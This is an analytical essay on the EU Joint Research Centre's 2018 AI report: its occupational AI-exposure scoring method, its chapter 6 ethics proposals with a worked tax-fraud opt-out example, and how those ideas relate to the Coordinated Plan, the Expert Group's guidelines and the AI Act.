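The task data came from the European Working Conditions Survey, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills and O*NET, a US database of occupations. Together they show how much each task matters in 119 occupations. Six researchers then marked which abilities each task absolutely requires. They discussed the results, repeated the exercise, and kept a link between a task and an ability if at least two of them had marked it. Other specialists did the same for the benchmarks.

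To measure research activity, the team counted how often each benchmark appeared in AI Topics, an archive of news and publications about AI. An occupation's score is then:

Exposure = sum over the 14 abilities of (the ability's weight in the occupation × its share of AI research activity)

If there were only two abilities, language with 80% of research activity and handling objects with 20%, an office job that is 75% language and 25% handling would score 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A cleaning job with the opposite mix would score 0.35. Because the weights in each occupation add up to one, a job that combines many abilities scores lower on any single one. Surgery, for example, requires skilled hands as well as good vision, so progress in image recognition affects it less than it affects the screening of offensive pictures.

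Office clerks, doctors and teachers were more exposed to AI than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants. Exposure generally rose with wages. Most of this exposure came through abilities for dealing with ideas, such as comprehension, searching for information and abstraction, and little came through abilities for dealing with people.

This departs from what many economists expected in 2018. In Bruegel's *The impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (2018), for instance, mid-level routine jobs are most at risk. But the new ranking does not show whether inequality will rise or fall. Inequality may fall if AI replaces highly paid professionals and rise if it makes them more productive. Tolan and colleagues thought AI would assist workers more often than replace them, but their score does not measure either effect.

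The team acknowledged that research activity is also an imperfect guide to progress, because effort can lead to a dead end. Their scores correlated with three other measures of exposure, but each correlation was below 0.5, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of method. The data on research activity stop in 2018. Social abilities had low exposure scores partly because benchmarks for them were lacking at the time, so the scores are weak evidence that work relying on these abilities is safe from systems that now converse fluently.

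The approach has remained in use longer than the scores. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same general idea to newer AI and cites two of the team's papers.

### What data from 2025 and 2026 add

Researchers can now examine how people use AI, rather than relying only on benchmarks, patents or expert opinion. *Working with AI* (2025) separates what a user wants to achieve from what the AI does. When someone asks how to repair a printer, the user's task is the repair and the AI's task is giving advice. This distinction helps to show whether AI assists with a task or performs it, which earlier exposure scores did not show.

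The share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do does not closely match how much AI is used in that occupation. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the two, measuring use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on conversations with Anthropic's AI model. The correlation is 0.60 across all the occupations compared and 0.48 among cognitive ones, so capability accounts for roughly 36% and 23% of the variation in use (the squares of the correlations). The rest may depend on cost, regulation, habit or how firms organise work, all of which can slow adoption.

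The same paper also distinguishes tasks that produce something from tasks that check it, and treats this distinction as separate from how routine a task is. Complex surgery is non-routine production, while comparing a document with a fixed standard is routine checking. The distinction matters for the reinstatement effect. If AI drafts a contract and a lawyer reviews it, the lawyer has lost one task and gained or expanded another, but the job title stays the same, so statistics based on new titles would not show the change.

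None of these measures counts the jobs that AI has destroyed or created, so they don't change the JRC's conclusion that the net effect on employment is "ambiguous". In 2018 the effect was unclear because there was hardly any AI use to study. There is plenty now, but its effect on employment is difficult to separate from everything else that affects hiring.

One way to do so is to compare occupations with high and low exposure before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. The exposure scores should come from before that date, because the effects of generative AI on those occupations may influence later scores. *Execution and Evaluation* acknowledges this problem with its own main measure, which reflects what AI could do in 2026. The scores of Tolan and colleagues avoid the problem because they use research data from 2018, but they are an old estimate of AI's reach, and the technology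 has since gone well beyond it.

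## The report's ethical proposals and its reception in EU policy

In chapter 6, which covers ethics, the JRC called for AI that is ethical by design and for two new rights. These proposals went further than its advice on jobs, which was mostly to be cautious and do more research. There is no support for a HUMAINT contribution to chapter 6, because the citations point to other JRC researchers. EU policymakers later took up several of the same concerns, but there is little evidence that they got them from the report.

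### Technology that carries values

The JRC begins by arguing that technology is not neutral. The people and organisations that build it put their own norms and interests into it, and it then changes how everyone else works, moves and communicates. The JRC therefore asks who benefits from AI, for what purpose and under what conditions, as well as whether humans stay in control.

For example, if an employer defines a good employee as someone who stays for ten years, software that ranks job applicants may put people with career breaks at the bottom, even though it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. The premise establishes only that someone has chosen a value, not which value the employer should choose.

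The JRC divides the issues into those that affect individuals and those that affect society, a distinction it takes from Stahl, Timmermans and Flick (2017). These are the main ones:

| Level | Issue | Concern in chapter 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Autonomy | People often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a bot |
| Individual | Identity | Profiling and targeted advertising can affect who people think they are |
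| Individual | Dignity | Devices with no moral responsibility may end up managing people |
| Individual | Privacy | Toys, fridges and meters send data to their makers, often without the owner's knowledge |
| Societal | Fairness | Algorithms can discriminate in criminal justice and recruitment |
| Societal | Accountability | It may be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision |
| Societal | Surveillance | The largest digital companies hold most personal data |
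| Societal | Democracy | Political campaigns can use personal data to target and manipulate voters |

The two levels overlap because private choices can together put pressure on everyone else. People who wear fitness trackers choose to monitor themselves, although the JRC notes that they often don't realise who else receives the data. If enough of them share it with insurers for a discount, those who refuse will pay more.

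The chapter's most practical proposals concern transparency. The JRC doubts that companies will ever publish all their code, because of intellectual property rights. It suggests that they instead disclose which variables a system uses, with their values and deviations, and the amount and type of training data. It also wants government and civil society to take part in audits, and says the main obstacle is lack of access to the training data. Disclosure would help outsiders ask better questions, but an auditor needs the records themselves to compare error rates between groups.

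The chapter contains at least one legal slip, attributing the right to receive and impart information to Article 10 of the European Court of Human Rights instead of the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court applies.

### Ethical by design

"Ethical by design" is modelled on data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already required organisations to build it into their systems. The JRC wanted them to build in transparency and accountability too, with audits against international standards.

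The report proposed three layers of work. Civil society would discuss who benefits from AI and which values it should serve. Forums of public bodies, companies and other groups would turn the results into strategies. Designers would then apply the agreed values throughout development, from choosing a diverse team to labelling data and assessing outcomes.

Engineers can turn parts of data protection into simple tests, such as whether a system deletes records after 30 days. Fairness is harder to test because a system may be unable to meet every fairness criterion at once, as in the earlier example of a tool for predicting reoffending. Someone has to choose which criteria to use before engineers can build the system. The JRC leaves this choice to public debate and does not explain who decides if people still disagree.

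### Where the two rights came from

The JRC reports that two new rights "are suggested". The wording is accurate, since it took both from other bodies.

The right to meaningful human contact would let people refuse care from a robot if they were uncomfortable with it. The JRC cites *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study published by the European Parliament. Such a study informs members of the Parliament but does not commit them, unlike the 2017 resolution on robots that the chapter cites elsewhere.

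This right would cost money. For example, a care home that has replaced its night staff with robots would have to hire someone before a resident could choose a human. The JRC does not say who would have to provide or pay for that person.

The other right is to refuse to be "profiled, tracked, measured, analysed, coached or manipulated". The verbs "measured", "analysed" and "coached" come from *Human rights in the robot age* (2017), which the Dutch research organisation Rathenau Institute wrote for the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU. Earlier in the chapter, the JRC attributes to the institute a right not to be "measured, analysed or coached".

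The remaining verbs probably come from the JRC's other source, cited as "CoE, 2017", but the reference list contains two Council of Europe documents from that year. One is a study of algorithms and human rights. The other, on AI and converging technologies, is on the website of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly. The JRC cites "2017b" for a point about publishing information on algorithms, which fits the study, so the "CoE, 2017" citation for the new right more likely refers to the Assembly document.

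The rights were not prominent even within the report. For the second right, the summary at the start of chapter 6 lists only profiling, tracking and measuring, and omits manipulation. The executive summary's paragraph on ethics mentions neither right.

### The problem of fraud detection

A general right to refuse profiling is a problem in cases such as tax fraud, where the people with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. The European Commission promoted AI for detecting tax fraud and money laundering in the annex to its *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which came out days after the JRC report.

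Suppose 100 out of 10,000 taxpayers evade tax, and the tax authority has to let people opt out of profiling. Most honest taxpayers don't bother, but most evaders do:

| | Opt out | Stay in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest taxpayers | 500 | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |
| Share who evade | 15% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even a perfect system would now find only a tenth of the evaders. The authority could investigate everyone who opted out, since they are about 15 times as likely to evade tax as the average taxpayer. But then it would investigate 500 honest people for using a right. If the authority ignores the refusals, the right protects mainly evaders, and everyone else has to make up the lost revenue.

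The right therefore needs exceptions, which the JRC does not discuss. The GDPR already had exceptions to similar rights. People can object to profiling, and their objection is final for direct marketing, but in other cases an organisation can continue if it has compelling grounds. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, although according to its recitals national law may authorise such decisions to monitor fraud and tax evasion. Chapter 6 does not explain what the new right would add to these rules.

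The practices described by the six verbs also need different safeguards. People can refuse coaching or targeted advertising with little harm to others, so an opt-out makes sense for these. Manipulation should be banned, because nobody should have to opt out of it. When the law requires a check, people need other protection, such as limits on the data, human review and a way to appeal.

The right could make it harder to detect discrimination. To check whether a system treats an ethnic group unfairly, an auditor needs data about that group, and some of its members may refuse to provide it. Chapter 6 also raises the question of whether the state should preserve data about society for future generations as a national asset, but it does not address what would happen to that record if many people opted out.

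### From the strategy to the Coordinated Plan

Later policy documents could be connected to the report by a citation, by people who worked on both, or by similar ideas. A citation shows that the drafters knew of the report. People who worked on both could have carried ideas in either direction. Similarity is the weakest evidence of a connection, because by 2018 many organisations were making the same points about AI.

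The European Commission had already decided on its general approach by April 2018, when its strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* set three aims: more investment and wider use of AI, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The strategy announced ethics guidelines and a plan with the member states, and it named accountability and transparency as principles. The JRC report cites the strategy, so if either influenced the other, the strategy influenced the report.

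The Joint Research Centre (JRC) launched the report on 4 December. Its announcement, *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), contrasts "AI for profit" and "AI for control" with a European alternative, "AI for society". It warns that European values may end up in "the dustbin of history" if Europe gets AI wrong. Chapter 1 of the report is calmer, telling Europeans not to feel intimidated or fearful and playing down the idea of a race.

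The announcement does not specify who represents profit or control. *The future of European AI is being written now*, a notice from the EU regional funding programme Interreg Central Europe, is more explicit, mentioning "competing visions" from the United States and China. It otherwise repeats the launch message, so it is publicity for the report rather than an independent assessment.

The slogan oversimplifies EU policy, because Europe also wanted profit and control, with limits on both. On 7 December, three days after the launch, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment, much of it intended to make European companies more competitive. The plan's annex supports AI for law enforcement.

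The Coordinated Plan cites the JRC report in a footnote, which refers to chapter 12, on data, and quotes the phrase "Data is the lifeline of AI". Neither the section on ethics nor the annex cites the report. The member states and the Commission prepared the plan between June and November, before the report came out, although Commission staff may have seen drafts.

In the annex, the European Commission lists AI's effect on human behaviour among the important considerations for developing and using AI, and names and describes HUMAINT in a footnote. The footnote shows that the drafters knew of the project's research aims, but not that they used any of its findings.

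The closest match in wording between the JRC report and the annex concerns local networks centred on Digital Innovation Hubs, which help businesses and public bodies to use new technology. This proposal is unrelated to HUMAINT or ethics. The report's executive summary recommends networks of local firms, public administrations, training institutions and civil society that would develop algorithms from local data for local needs. The annex makes almost the same proposal without a citation, but omits civil society. The match is too specific to be a coincidence, but the text could have been copied in either direction within the Commission.

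"Ethics by design" also appears in the annex, as a key principle that the Commission promised to include in its calls for research proposals. The annex's version is narrower than the JRC's, focusing on data protection, competition law and unbiased data from the start of the design process, with no role for the public in choosing the values.

### The High-Level Expert Group

The 52-member High-Level Expert Group produced the ethics guidelines. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, traces its mandate to the Commission's 2018 strategy.

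The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published the first version of its ethics guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), two weeks after the JRC report. The opening chapter, on the guidelines' purpose, refers to the Commission's communications of April and December but not to the report.

The people involved are a stronger link between the report and the Expert Group. Three of the seven people on the report's editorial board, Virginia Dignum, Barry O'Sullivan and Andrea Renda, also belonged to the group. O'Sullivan later presented the final guidelines in slides dated June 2019. All three could have told the group about the report, but the group had been meeting since June 2018, so they could equally have brought the group's ideas into their comments on the JRC's drafts.

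After more than 500 comments from the public, the group presented the final version in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies extreme risks, lists seven requirements, which amount to the following:

- people can make their own decisions and supervise the system
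- the system is safe and can cope with errors
- it protects privacy and handles data properly
- outsiders can find out how it works
- it treats different groups fairly
- it benefits society and the environment
- someone is answerable for its results

Chapter 6 covers most of these topics, but a shared source can explain much of the overlap. The JRC repeatedly cites a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, and the Commission asked the Expert Group to build on that body's work.

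The Expert Group went further than the JRC by adding a list of questions for assessing a particular system and by acknowledging that good aims can conflict. Transparency, for example, may help people misuse a system, and correcting bias may require data that privacy rules protect. The group advised developers to document such trade-offs, but its guidelines were voluntary.

### The White Paper and the AI Act

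The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI, uses HUMAINT's research as evidence. Its passage on bias cites the study of juvenile justice in Catalonia by Tolan and colleagues. That study came out after the JRC report and had a clear result. This citation is better evidence of HUMAINT's influence on policy than any similarity between chapter 6 and later law.

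The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act refers to the Expert Group's guidelines but does not cite the JRC report. Several of its rules nevertheless deal with problems raised in chapter 6:

| Issue | JRC in 2018 | AI Act in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | May endanger privacy, equality and freedom | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context; applies since February 2025 |
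| Machines that seem human | People need to know what they are dealing with | Providers must design systems to inform people unless it is obvious; applies since August 2026 |
| Manipulation | A right to refuse it | Bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm; applies since February 2025 |
| Profiling | A right to refuse it | Bans or regulates certain uses, with no general right to refuse |
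| Care by robots | A right to human contact | No such right |

The JRC warned about social scoring but did not propose the ban that the EU's AI Act later introduced. It suggested two rights that people could exercise for themselves, whereas the Act mostly places duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI, which avoids the opt-out problem. The Act also classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

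### "Human-centred" as a slogan

Both the JRC and the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence promised AI that puts people first. The Expert Group's draft defined this as making human values "always the primary consideration". Few people would object to that definition, but it does not help to choose between people whose interests conflict, such as those in the tax example who want privacy and those who depend on public services.

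In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Expert Group, called the guidelines "ethics washing". He objected that the group had replaced firm "red lines", including one against social scoring, with softer language about critical concerns. He also considered "trustworthy AI" a confused idea, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

Defenders have mostly answered a different objection, that ethics holds back European companies. Correia and Reyes, in *R&I enabling artificial intelligence*, call the EU's principles "a strength and not an obstacle" and expect them to increase trust in technology. The Expert Group likewise argued that people would use AI more if they trusted it. That may be true, but the principles are still vague. The AI Act is a better reply to Metzinger because its ban on social scoring is binding and carries fines.

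### AI Watch and HUMAINT's later work

Under the Coordinated Plan, AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service, was to help the Commission and the member states agree on common indicators for the development and use of AI. The annex also gave it the task of studying AI in public services, including the risks and what helps or hinders its use. These tasks continued the report's comparisons of countries more than its questions about human behaviour.

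HUMAINT later became more involved in lawmaking. According to Emilia Gómez's speaker profile for CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, the team provides technical and scientific expertise for the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as part of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The Digital Services Act addresses one of the obstacles the JRC identified in chapter 6 by allowing the Commission to require the largest platforms to provide data and explain how their algorithms work.
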